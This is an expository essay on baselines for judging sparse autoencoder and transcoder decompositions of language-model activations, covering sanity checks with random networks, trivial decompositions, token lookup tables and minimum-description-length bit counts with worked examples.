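# Baselines for judging explanation complexity: raw neurons, random networks and trivial decompositions

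## What a decomposition claims and what it is compared with

A language model works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer every token has its own list of numbers. Those numbers are the model's activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, the list that travels from layer to layer is the residual stream: a layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Attention layers carry information from one token to another, while MLP layers (for multi-layer perceptron) treat each token by itself. With attention left out, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe the update that one MLP layer makes in essentially this form:

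h_new = h + W_out σ(W_in γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

Here h is the residual stream at one token, γ normalizes it, the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. A neuron is one coordinate of σ's output.

Because σ acts on one coordinate at a time, rotating the axes would change what the layer computes, which gives some reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful. Gurnee and colleagues call such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so its coordinates could be rotated freely if the surrounding weights were rotated to match. Raw neurons are therefore a strong baseline for any decomposition of an MLP layer, much stronger than residual stream coordinates are for a decomposition of the residual stream.

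Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they stand for more than one thing, which makes them less suitable as the parts of a decomposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. How common such neurons are depends on the layer. Gurnee and colleagues found heavy mixing of properties in early layers, but also found middle-layer neurons that seem to respond to a single property, such as the text being Python code.

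The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition (2022)* proposes that a network can represent more features (recognizable properties of the input) than it has dimensions, and studies the effect in toy networks that squeeze, for example, five features into two dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction, and the directions overlap. The overlap causes interference, which the network can tolerate if each feature is rarely active. As a formula, in the version of Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, the hypothesis is that

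x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

where x is an activation vector with n coordinates, the f's are feature directions, m is far larger than n, and almost all of the a's are zero on any given token.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with one neuron that is either on or off and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires on only one input, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Minimizing the loss therefore favors a polysemantic neuron, even though the example involves no superposition.

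### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If superposition holds, the feature directions exist but nobody has a list of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to learn the list from activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into latent activations z, and its decoder rebuilds x from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes

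‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the latent activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. Column j of W_dec is the direction of latent j, and row j of W_enc determines when that latent is active. Latents usually far outnumber dimensions. For the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues used 73,728 latents, or 32 per dimension.

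A transcoder uses the same two equations as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. The first term of the loss becomes ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖², where TC(x) is the transcoder's output. A transcoder therefore approximates part of the network's computation, whereas an SAE describes a state of the network. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of parts behind a given behavior. The direct effect of one transcoder latent on another in a later layer is the first latent's activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the first latent's decoder direction and the second latent's encoder direction. Researchers can compute this number from the weights without running the model on any text.

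Neither loss has a term for human understanding or for what later layers do with the activations. Sparse parts might turn out to be readable, and they might turn out to be the network's own, but the losses don't optimize for either. Someone who presents a dictionary as a simpler account of a network could therefore be making any of three separate claims. The first is that the decomposition is short, with few parts and few active at a time for a given error. The second is that its parts are easy to describe. The third and most ambitious is that they are the parts the network learned to use. A latent that is active on the word "the" is very easy to describe, but its existence is poor evidence that training the network put it there. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

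### The scores

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. If a token activates 50 of 16,000 latents on average, L0 is 50.

Explained variance measures reconstruction:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation vector. Guessing the average every time scores 0, perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an error equal to 29% of the variance scores 0.71. Some papers report the complement, the fraction of variance unexplained. Explained variance means little without L0 beside it, since more active latents make reconstruction easier. Other scores move with L0 too, which is why Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for SAEs, advise comparing methods at several levels of sparsity.

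A reconstruction x̂ can be close to x and still lose information the network uses. To check, researchers replace x with x̂ while the model runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. SAEBench rescales the result as "loss recovered", which is 1 if the substitution doesn't increase the loss and 0 if it is as bad as replacing the activations with zeros. For example, if the loss is 3.0 originally, 8.0 with zeros and 3.5 with the substitution, loss recovered is 0.9. KL divergence also measures the effect of the substitution, by comparing the model's whole next-token distribution before and after, and is 0 if the predictions are identical. Neither measure is useful for an untrained network, because its predictions are bad with or without the substitution.

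Reconstruction and substitution can rank the same methods in opposite orders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) replaced MLP layers with either transcoders or the layer's own most active neurons plus a small trained correction. The neurons with the correction preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, but left more variance unexplained.

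Autointerpretability scores measure how well a unit can be described. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of a neuron from passages that activate it, then predict the neuron's activations from the description alone. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

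Simulation takes a lot of compute, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests with yes-or-no answers that take less. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo works, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". In simulation, a good description leads the language model to predict a high value on "stop" in "don't stop now" and zero on the other words. In detection, the language model has to pick out "don't stop now" as an activating passage and reject "the bus stop". In fuzzing, it sees "don't stop now" with one word marked and decides whether the mark is in the right place. The description "the word stop" is too broad and will lead the model to pick out "the bus stop" by mistake in detection. According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring is biased toward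 recall, so it penalizes this kind of error only lightly.

Paulo and colleagues found that, of these tests, fuzzing agreed best with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69, against 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection). They also found that descriptions written from a latent's strongest activations fit its weaker ones less well, so two autointerpretability scores are comparable only if both come from the same range of activations. All three tests concern the inputs that activate a latent, so a latent can score well without affecting anything the model does.

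Sparse probing works in the other direction, from a concept to the units that track it. Gurnee and colleagues trained linear classifiers on at most k neurons, and SAEBench applies the same test to latents. With k = 1, the test might measure how well one latent separates French text from other text. The result depends heavily on the negative examples. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if a dataset contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, the probe cannot distinguish a unit for politicians from a unit for people.

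*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether editing chosen latents changes one attribute and leaves others intact. A researcher runs the model on a prompt about Paris, overwrites the chosen latents with their values from a prompt about Tokyo, and reads the continuation. If those latents encode the continent and nothing else, "Paris is in the continent of" should now continue with "Asia", and "People in Paris speak" should still continue with "French". The Cause score is the share of intended changes that occur, the Isolation score is the share of other attributes that stay the same, and the final score is their average. An edit that does nothing scores 0 on Cause and 1 on Isolation, while one that replaces Paris with Tokyo entirely scores roughly 1 and 0. Both average about 0.5 without any disentangling, so a method that reports 0.7 is only about 0.2 above this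 baseline.

### The logic of a sanity check

RAVEL's floor can be worked out on paper, but for most scores someone has to find it by building a system that lacks the property in question and scoring that system. The template for this kind of test comes from image classification. A saliency map is meant to mark the pixels that mattered for a classifier's decision, and for years people judged the maps largely by whether they looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each step. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which left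 no relation between image and label to explain, and Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which involves no classifier, produced strikingly similar pictures.

If a method's output stays the same when the learned weights are replaced with random ones, the output cannot be evidence about what the network learned. A change in the output proves much less, since a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong about them. The result also depends on how similarity is measured. For integrated gradients, the randomized maps still looked like the original bird, but the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost immediately.

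Researchers usually compare dictionaries by their average scores and not by the outputs themselves, and two dictionaries can get the same autointerpretability score with entirely different latents. If dictionaries from a trained and a random network get the same score, that score is not good evidence of learned structure, but the trained network's latents may still be meaningful.

Probing studies had found the same problem in language. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers to predict grammatical tags from the hidden states of recurrent networks. A network with random weights came within 3 percentage points of the best of the trained networks on parts of speech, and within 8 on a harder set of tags. With 1% of the classifier's training data, the random network did worse than assigning each word its most frequent tag.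 Its states preserved the identity of neighboring words very well, so a classifier with enough data could apparently memorize which tags went with which words.

The result of a comparison can depend on what the baseline holds fixed. *No Training Required* (Wieting and Kiela, 2019) compared trained sentence encoders with random ones. On a question-classification task, averaging 300-dimensional word vectors gave 81.5% accuracy, and a trained encoder with 4,096 dimensions gave 90.8%. Most of that gain came from size, since randomly projecting the same word vectors up to 4,096 dimensions gave 88.8%. The word vectors were trained in every case, so the experiment tests the effect of training the encoder but not of training the word vectors.

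### Which baseline answers which question

| Baseline | What it consists of | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | The MLP layer's own coordinates, often with only the most active kept | Did a new basis help? |
| Principal components | Orthogonal directions, ordered by how much variance each captures | Did sparsity help? |
| Random dictionary | Directions drawn at random and held there, or near there | Did learning the directions help? |
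| Random network | The usual dictionary, trained on a network with random weights | Did training the network matter? |
| Trivial decomposition | For example, one latent for every stored input | Can a method win the score without finding structure? |

None of these comparisons is perfectly controlled. Principal components are dense, unlike SAE features, but they are also orthogonal and can't outnumber the dimensions, so sparsity doesn't account for all of a gap between the two. A random dictionary may still have a trained encoder, which can learn a good deal about when to use bad directions. For random networks, it matters whether the token embeddings are random too. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions. It applied the logic of Adebayo and colleagues to SAEs and found similar scores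 for trained and random transformers in many settings. SAEBench describes an extreme trivial decomposition, in which an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 and provide no insight.

The baselines also test different claims. Beating raw neurons on fuzzing is good evidence that the new parts are easier to describe, but it doesn't show whether the network uses them. Testing whether training produced the parts requires the random network. The claim that a description is shorter is hard to test with any of the five baselines, because a dictionary can lower its L0 by using more latents or allowing a larger error, and nothing so far determines how to weigh these against each other. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) dealt with a similar problem in probes and proposed counting bits. On the lowest layer of ELMo,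 an early language model, a probe reached 93.7% accuracy on real parts of speech and 96.3% on tags assigned to words at random, so accuracy was higher on the meaningless task. Including the bits needed for the probe, sending the real tags took 163 kilobits, compared with 267 for the random tags.

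## Measuring the length of an explanation in bits

The same way of counting bits works for a decomposition. A sender has a model's activations for a long text, and a receiver wants to rebuild them to within an agreed error. Both already have the decoder. For each token, the sender transmits which latents are active and how strongly, and the receiver adds up the corresponding directions. The code length is the number of bits this takes per token. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits among those that are accurate enough.

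If k of m latents are active and each value takes b bits, then

code length = log₂ C(m, k) + k × b

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of m. With 8 latents and 2 active, there are 28 possible pairs, so naming the pair takes log₂ 28, or about 4.8 bits. At 3 bits per value the total is 10.8.

The formula doesn't include the error, and any code can be shortened by making it less accurate. To correct for this, we can tune two decompositions until their errors match, or add the bits needed to correct the larger error. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its code length has terms for the active set, the values, the residual (whatever the dictionary missed) and the dictionary's own weights, divided by the number of tokens. The last term is small for an ordinary dictionary. A dictionary of 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions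 has about 170 million weights, which at 16 bits each add about 5 bits per token over 500 million tokens. This hardly matters as long as the code lengths of both decompositions include their weights.

Fel and colleagues also justified their choice of error by rounding the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and measuring performance on three tasks. Classification and segmentation barely suffered until explained variance fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed about 0.9. A tolerance of 20% is therefore defensible for classification and segmentation but too loose for depth estimation.

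### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing between SAEs by code length, and called the SAEs chosen this way MDL-SAEs. The researcher first sets a tolerance, either for the reconstruction error or for the damage to the model's next-token predictions, and trains SAEs of various widths and sparsities that meet it. The researcher then rounds the latent activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows and keeps the SAE with the shortest code. The code length is the entropy of each latent's rounded values, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all latents, so a latent that is almost always zero adds almost nothing to the length.

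Sparser explanations often have shorter codes, since each active latent takes bits to encode. But the code can also get longer as L0 falls, because a lower L0 usually requires a wider dictionary, which increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent.

One example is feature splitting, where a wider SAE replaces one latent with several more specific ones. Suppose that properties A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE with one on-off latent for each has an L0 of 0.2 and a code length of 0.938 bits. Another SAE has three latents, for "A only", "B only" and "both". It reconstructs equally well and has a lower L0, 0.19, but its code is longer, at 0.954 bits. If A and B instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the three latents need only 0.598 bits and splitting is worthwhile. L0 favors splitting in both cases. (The percentages are made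 up, but the argument is the paper's.)

Hierarchies can produce the opposite error. Suppose half of all inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. With separate latents for "bird" and "other animal", L0 is 0.5 and the code takes 1.62 bits. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is on, takes 1.5 bits, but L0 rises to 0.75 because two latents are active for every bird. Minimizing L0 would therefore select the separate latents, even though their code is longer.

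These differences depend on coding each latent separately. A code that exploited the fact that "A only" and "B only" never occur together would be equally short for both dictionaries in the splitting example. Ayonrinde and colleagues have a reason for not allowing that, which is that they want people to be able to understand each latent without checking the others. They call the requirement independent additivity. The explanation of several latents together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations:

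e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

The sum is ordinary vector addition for activations, but closer to stringing adjectives together for descriptions in words. A linear decoder satisfies the vector version automatically, and so do principal components, random directions and the raw activations. The condition therefore excludes complicated nonlinear decoders, which might compress better, but not the usual baselines. We can't tell from a bit count whether the descriptions in words combine this way.

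Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs with different widths and sparsities on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits. All the SAEs reached the same test error, a mean squared error of 0.0150, and rounding the active values to about 5 bits each changed it by only about 0.0001. Narrow SAEs with a high L0 had long codes because they used many active values per image, and their latents looked like dots or small fragments. Very wide and sparse SAEs had long codes because identifying the active latents took many bits, and their latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be reused across digits.

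The shortest code also had the most sensible-looking parts, which is encouraging. But the result comes from one small dataset, the judgment about strokes came from looking at a sample of latents, and the experiment compared SAEs only with other SAEs.

For language models, the paper offers a calculation for GPT-2. It uses a rougher formula, L0 × (b + log₂ m), which names each active latent separately and so also pays for their order. An open-source SAE with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65 comes to 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending all 768 raw activations at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. For a one-hot code, with a latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, the paper gives 13,993 bits, but this appears to be a slip. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so naming a sequence takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. The formula adds 7 bits for the value, which makes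 2,006. Multiplying by 7 gives the paper's number. With the correction, the SAE still has the shortest code, but the one-hot code beats the dense one. (One latent per stored activation would be far shorter still, at about 29 bits for 500 million tokens, if nobody charged for the dictionary.)

A more serious problem with the dense figure is that the SAE explained 93% of the variance, while the calculation treats the other two codes as lossless. Ayonrinde and colleagues call this mismatch slightly unfair, but it accounts for most of the gap.

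### What a Gaussian code needs

A fair dense baseline has to be allowed the same error. Information theory gives the cost for Gaussian data: a variable with variance σ² and permitted mean squared error D takes at least ½ log₂(σ²/D) bits. Halving the permitted error always costs another half a bit. For n independent variables with equal variances (the isotropic case), if a share u of the variance may go unexplained, the total is

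(n/2) × log₂(1/u)

For GPT-2, with n = 768 and u = 0.07, this is about 1,473 bits instead of 5,376. Naming the SAE's active latents as an unordered set reduces its code to about 1,103 bits, so the SAE's code is still shorter, but by about 25% instead of 74%.

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, which makes the Gaussian code shorter. The classical solution is reverse water-filling, which *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (Qian, Salehkalaibar and colleagues, 2024) reviews. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the principal components, the method sets a level ν so that the components' errors add up to the permitted total. Every component with a variance above ν gets ½ log₂(λ/ν) bits and ends up with error ν. A component below ν gets no bits, and the receiver fills in its average.

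For a given total variance, components with equal variances need the most bits. With two components of variance 1 and an allowed total error of 0.2, each component needs ½ log₂ 10 bits, for a total of 3.32 bits. If the variances are instead 1.9 and 0.1, the small component can be dropped and the large one needs only 2.12 bits.

This code uses only the activations' covariance. It doesn't require them to be Gaussian, because Gaussian data are the hardest to compress for a given covariance and squared error. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the bits the best code needs, and other distributions can need fewer. *Matched Generators for the Karhunen–Loève Transform* (2026) refers to a theorem that, for mixtures of Gaussians, coding along principal components is in general not the best choice. If superposition is right, activations are far from Gaussian, and a sparse dictionary should be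 able to encode them in fewer bits than the formula gives.

The Gaussian code is more a way to measure length than a practical format, because it has to use different numbers of bits for different components. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) explains that the low-precision hardware formats used to run compressed language models generally don't allow this. Those formats often work better when the variance is spread evenly across components, whereas the Gaussian code works better when it is uneven.

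### A worked example (author's illustration)

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations of dimension 2,304 from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, explained variance was 0.852. The bit counts below are illustrative calculations based on these settings, not results from their paper. For simplicity, they assume that exactly 160 latents are active on every token.

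Identifying which 160 of 73,728 latents are active takes about 1,641 bits. Their values, at an assumed 8 bits each, take another 1,280, for a total of 2,921. More than half of the description is therefore used to identify the active latents. An isotropic Gaussian code with the same error needs 2,304 × ½ log₂(1/0.148), or about 3,175 bits, so the SAE's description is 8% shorter.

That lead is sensitive to the number of bits per value. At 4 bits the SAE needs 2,281 bits, and its lead grows to 28%. It breaks even at about 9.6 bits per value, and at 10 it needs 3,241 bits and falls behind. The explained variance of 0.852 is for unrounded values, and rounding to 4 bits would add some error. If that error lowered explained variance to about 0.78, it would cancel out the 640 bits saved. On MNIST, rounding to 5 bits added almost no error, but that is weak evidence about Gemma.

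The result also depends on the counting method. The rougher formula of Ayonrinde and colleagues gives 3,867 bits at 8 bits per value, which would make the SAE's description the longer one. But the figure of 1,641 bits applies when all sets of 160 latents are equally likely, and giving frequent latents shorter codes would lower it. The Gaussian figure is strictly a limit for coding many tokens together. Coding one vector at a time adds at most about 18 bits here, according to a bound in Qian and colleagues, provided that sender and receiver share unlimited random numbers.

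The assumption of equal variances matters more than any of this. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) found that the variances of language-model representations follow a power law, in which component i has a variance proportional to 1/i^α for some positive α. The table shows the results for two values of α, both at an explained variance of 0.852.

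| Code | Bits per token |
|---|---|
| SAE, 8 bits per value | 2,921 |
| SAE, 4 bits per value | 2,281 |
| Gaussian, equal variances | 3,175 |
| Gaussian, variances proportional to 1/√i | 2,878 |
| Gaussian, variances proportional to 1/i | 1,315 |

With a mild decay of 1/√i, the Gaussian code already takes fewer bits than the SAE does at 8 bits per value. With 1/i, the Gaussian code takes fewer bits in total than the SAE uses just to name its latents, so the SAE would need more bits even if its values took none.

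The layer's covariance determines which row applies, and it is easy to estimate from a sample of activations. Indirect evidence suggests that the variances in this layer are unequal. Korznikov and colleagues found that random decoder directions explained much more variance when drawn from the activations' covariance than when drawn uniformly (0.570 against 0.430). With equal variances, the two methods would have been the same. So the 8% lead over the isotropic code is poor evidence that the SAE gives a shorter description than the covariance alone. If an SAE's code is no shorter than one based on the covariance, its length is no evidence of sparse structure, since Gaussian noise with the same covariance would be just as compressible. Separately, the SAE's latents might still be easier to describe than principal components.

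A very short covariance code can also be a sign that the error measure is too loose. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single principal component held 78% of the variance in the middle of Gemma-2-2B because of massive activations, a few enormous values that occur in particular dimensions and on particular tokens. If the other components shared the remaining 22% equally, the Gaussian code would need only about 666 bits to explain 0.852 of the variance, but it could lose two thirds of the variance outside that one component. SAEs benefit in the same way. Those that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

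The 78% probably doesn't apply to the worked example, because one fixed direction would then explain more than the 0.570 that the random decoder achieved with 160 latents. Where such a component exists, it makes sense to remove it before computing either code length, or to set the tolerance by the effect on the model's predictions. A covariance code that is optimal for squared error may not be optimal for predictions, so setting the tolerance this way could change the ranking.

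### Why equal L0 is not equal length

The dictionary with random directions, which explained 0.570 of the variance, had the same width and L0 as the trained one, so naming its latents and sending their values takes the same 2,921 bits. But it leaves 0.430 of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.148 for the trained dictionary. If the unexplained part is Gaussian with equal variances, closing the gap takes 2,304 × ½ log₂(0.430/0.148), or about 1,770 more bits. The table uses 8 bits per value and applies the same correction to the other decoders that Korznikov and colleagues tested at this L0.

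| Decoder directions | Explained variance | Extra bits to reach 0.852 | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0 | 2,921 |
| Kept close to random starting values | 0.785 | 621 | 3,542 |
| Random, drawn from the covariance | 0.570 | 1,773 | 4,694 |
| Random, drawn uniformly | 0.430 | 2,241 | 5,162 |

The four have the same L0, but in bits the last three are longer than the isotropic Gaussian code, which has no dictionary. The corrections are upper estimates, because a residual with unequal variances would take fewer bits to send, so the differences between the rows could shrink. Even so, training the directions reduces the error, which L0 does not measure. This doesn't show that the trained directions are the network's own features, because directions that only followed the covariance more closely could also reduce the error.

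Dictionary width also changes the length. Naming 160 latents takes 1,641 bits with a dictionary of 73,728 and about 1,293 with one of 16,384. Grouping the latents has a much larger effect. Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries whose directions are grouped into blocks, each active or inactive as a whole. If the 73,728 latents formed blocks of four and 40 blocks were active, there would still be 160 values to send, but naming the blocks would take only about 408 bits. On DINOv3, their block dictionaries generally had shorter codes than ordinary SAEs at the same tolerance, with the minimum usually at two to four dimensions per block. They caution that the minima are shallow and trust the direction of the effect more than the exact block size. They compared only learned dictionaries, so their results don't show whether either kind beats the covariance.

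Comparing an SAE with a baseline that has the same number of coefficients can also favor the SAE, because it ignores the bits needed to specify which latents are active. Delisle and Tan found that SAEs with 64 active latents reconstructed the variance outside the first principal component better than 64 principal components did. A fixed set of principal components needs no such bits, but for Gemma-2-2B, specifying 64 latents from the SAE's dictionary of 9,216 takes about 547. Those bits could encode the coefficients of 68 more principal components at 8 bits each, so a comparison at equal bits would use roughly 132 components.

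### Short codes with mixed parts

A code can be short and accurate and still have parts that are hard to describe. If two concepts nearly always occur together, one latent that points along the sum of their directions can replace two separate latents with almost the same accuracy and about half the bits, but it represents both concepts at once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a framework for judging explanations of neural networks, therefore treats the number of bits as a measure of conciseness, one of several virtues an explanation can have.

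In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) measure length by L0, the number of active latents, and leave out the dictionary's weights. They prove that requiring each latent to match a single concept never reduces the L0 needed for a given error. Under some simplifying assumptions, this requirement strictly increases the L0 needed whenever the best unrestricted SAE mixes concepts. The size of the increase depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. In their experiment on synthetic data, with 20 concepts in six dimensions, SAEs penalized for mixing concepts needed more active latents or made larger errors.

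## Decompositions that score well without finding structure

For most of these scores, some decomposition gets a perfect or nearly perfect result but explains nothing. The simplest of these decompositions can be worked out by hand. Each does badly on something the score doesn't measure, so it also shows which other numbers have to be reported with the score.

### One latent per stored activation

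Suppose we give every activation vector in the data its own latent, which has that vector as its direction and is active only on that token. L0 is 1 and the reconstruction is perfect, so explained variance and loss recovered are both 1. No SAE can do better on sparsity and error together. For the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used, identifying the active latent takes only 29 bits.

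The dictionary for this decomposition has one vector per token. Each vector has 2,304 numbers, so at 16 bits per number the dictionary takes 36,864 bits per token. The SAE in the worked example needed 2,921 bits per token, plus about 5 for its dictionary. Any code length that includes the dictionary therefore rules this decomposition out.

Testing on new text also rules it out. Ayonrinde and colleagues liken extremely sparse solutions to a nearest-neighbor method, since one latent can at best match a new token to the most similar stored vector. If activations were Gaussian with equal variances in all 2,304 dimensions, 29 bits could explain at most 1.7% of the variance, by the formula in the previous section. Real activations are more repetitive, so the true figure would be higher, but still far below 100%.

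A dictionary of stored activations is not trivial if it is small and has to work on new text. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built one by trying to rebuild each activation in the data from those already stored. Their method picks the stored vector that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats with what remains for a fixed number of steps. If the final error is above a threshold, the method adds the activation to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a smaller error and a larger dictionary.

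With about 1.2 million tokens of data, these dictionaries generally preserved the predictions of Pythia models better than ReLU SAEs did, but worse than TopK SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B they did substantially worse than SAEs. Each latent is labeled with the token and prompt it was taken from, but the label can be misleading. For example, one latent in Llama 3.1 70B came from the token "a" but was most active on text about helping students with homework.

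### The identity and the mean

The identity decomposition treats each coordinate of the activation vector as a separate part. It has no reconstruction error, but practically every part is active on every token. SAEBench (Karvonen et al.) includes a similar baseline that fits principal components to 200 million activations and keeps every component. This only rotates the axes, so reconstruction is perfect and L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions.

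Any reasonable limit on L0 excludes the identity, as long as L0 is a count. A percentage is easy to manipulate. In Gemma-2-2B the identity has 2,304 active parts, and if we add 71,424 latents that are never active, only 3.1% of the dictionary is active on a token. (In an MLP layer many coordinates can be close to zero anyway, which makes raw neurons a serious rival and not a trivial one.)

Replacing every activation with the average vector requires no latents, so L0 is 0 and the code takes no bits. The explained variance is exactly 0, but this baseline can score better in papers that divide the error by the activation's squared length instead of its squared distance from the average. If the average vector accounts for 80% of the typical squared length, the relative error on that measure is only 0.2.

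Loss recovered has the same problem because it compares a substitution with zeros. In the earlier example, the loss was 3.0 originally and 8.0 with zeros. If substituting the mean gave a loss of 6.0, the mean would score 0.4 without any latents. An SAE's decoder bias can store the mean, so part of the SAE's score can come from the bias alone. Using the loss with the mean as the baseline, instead of the loss with zeros, removes that part.

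### Token lookup

A token table is a stronger baseline. It stores the average activation vector for each token in the vocabulary and uses it as the reconstruction wherever that token appears. Its L0 is 1, and specifying the entry takes at most 15.6 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, or none if the receiver already has the text.

The table's explained variance is the share of the variance that lies between tokens rather than between occurrences of the same token. Suppose activations have one coordinate, with values of 6 for "bank" in a river context, 4 for "bank" in a financial context, and 2 and 0 for two occurrences of "cat". The overall average is 3 and the variance is 5. The table stores 5 for "bank" and 1 for "cat", which leaves a mean squared error of 1 and an explained variance of 0.8, even though the table does not distinguish the two meanings of "bank".

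A lookup table with one latent per token should get close to perfect autointerpretability scores, because "the token *bank*" completely describes when that token's latent is active. The table fails wherever the activation depends on context. A larger table could have an entry for every pair of tokens, but for GPT-2 that is already 2.5 billion entries. Adding more context eventually gives one entry per stored activation. If the table ignores even the current token, its only entry is the mean activation.

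Researchers first used token lookup tables as a baseline for descriptions of neurons. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes how OpenAI's 2023 study compared GPT-4's explanations with a table of each neuron's average activation on each token. OpenAI says the comparison also helped it find many neurons that do more than respond to individual tokens, including some that respond to similes.

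### Adding a token table to an SAE

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, examined how much an ordinary SAE acts as a lookup table for tokens. In a public set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, they estimated that 35% to 45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. In layer 8, 76% of latents activated on at least one token presented without context.

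They attribute this to short contexts dominating the training data. A few tokens and token pairs occur millions of times more often than an arbitrary phrase, and the last few tokens determine much of an activation even in deep layers. An SAE can therefore greatly reduce its error by memorizing the common tokens and pairs.

They then gave the SAE a table so that it would not have to learn one. The encoder stays the same, and the decoder gets an extra term:

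x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec + T(t)

where T(t) is the table's vector for the current token t. They initialized it to half of the activation that the model produces for the token alone, after a beginning-of-text marker, and trained it together with the SAE.

On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the SAEs with tables reached the same reconstruction error with about 25% fewer active latents. On Pythia-1.4B, Dooms and Wilhelm used 50 active latents and measured how much the reconstruction increased the model's loss.

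| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK SAE | TopK SAE with table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The table helps less in deeper layers, removing 41% of the damage at layer 12 and 22% at layer 20. These SAEs were trained on only 70 million tokens, and a fully trained SAE might make up some of the difference.

The improvement doesn't show how much the table would supply by itself, but two other measurements give some indication. In more than 20% of 128-token prompts, the activation at the last token was closer to that token's context-free activation than to any other token's. This held at every layer and in every model tested, including Gemma 2B with its vocabulary of about 256,000. The share of the context-free activation that remained in the table after training was 0.5 to 0.6 in GPT-2 and 0.4 to 0.45 in Pythia. But according to the blog version of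 *Tokenized SAEs*, this factor depends on where training starts, so it is a rough guide at best. According to the same post, the last few tokens approximate activations well in squared error but don't come close to preserving the model's loss. A token table is therefore a much stronger baseline for explained variance than for loss recovered.

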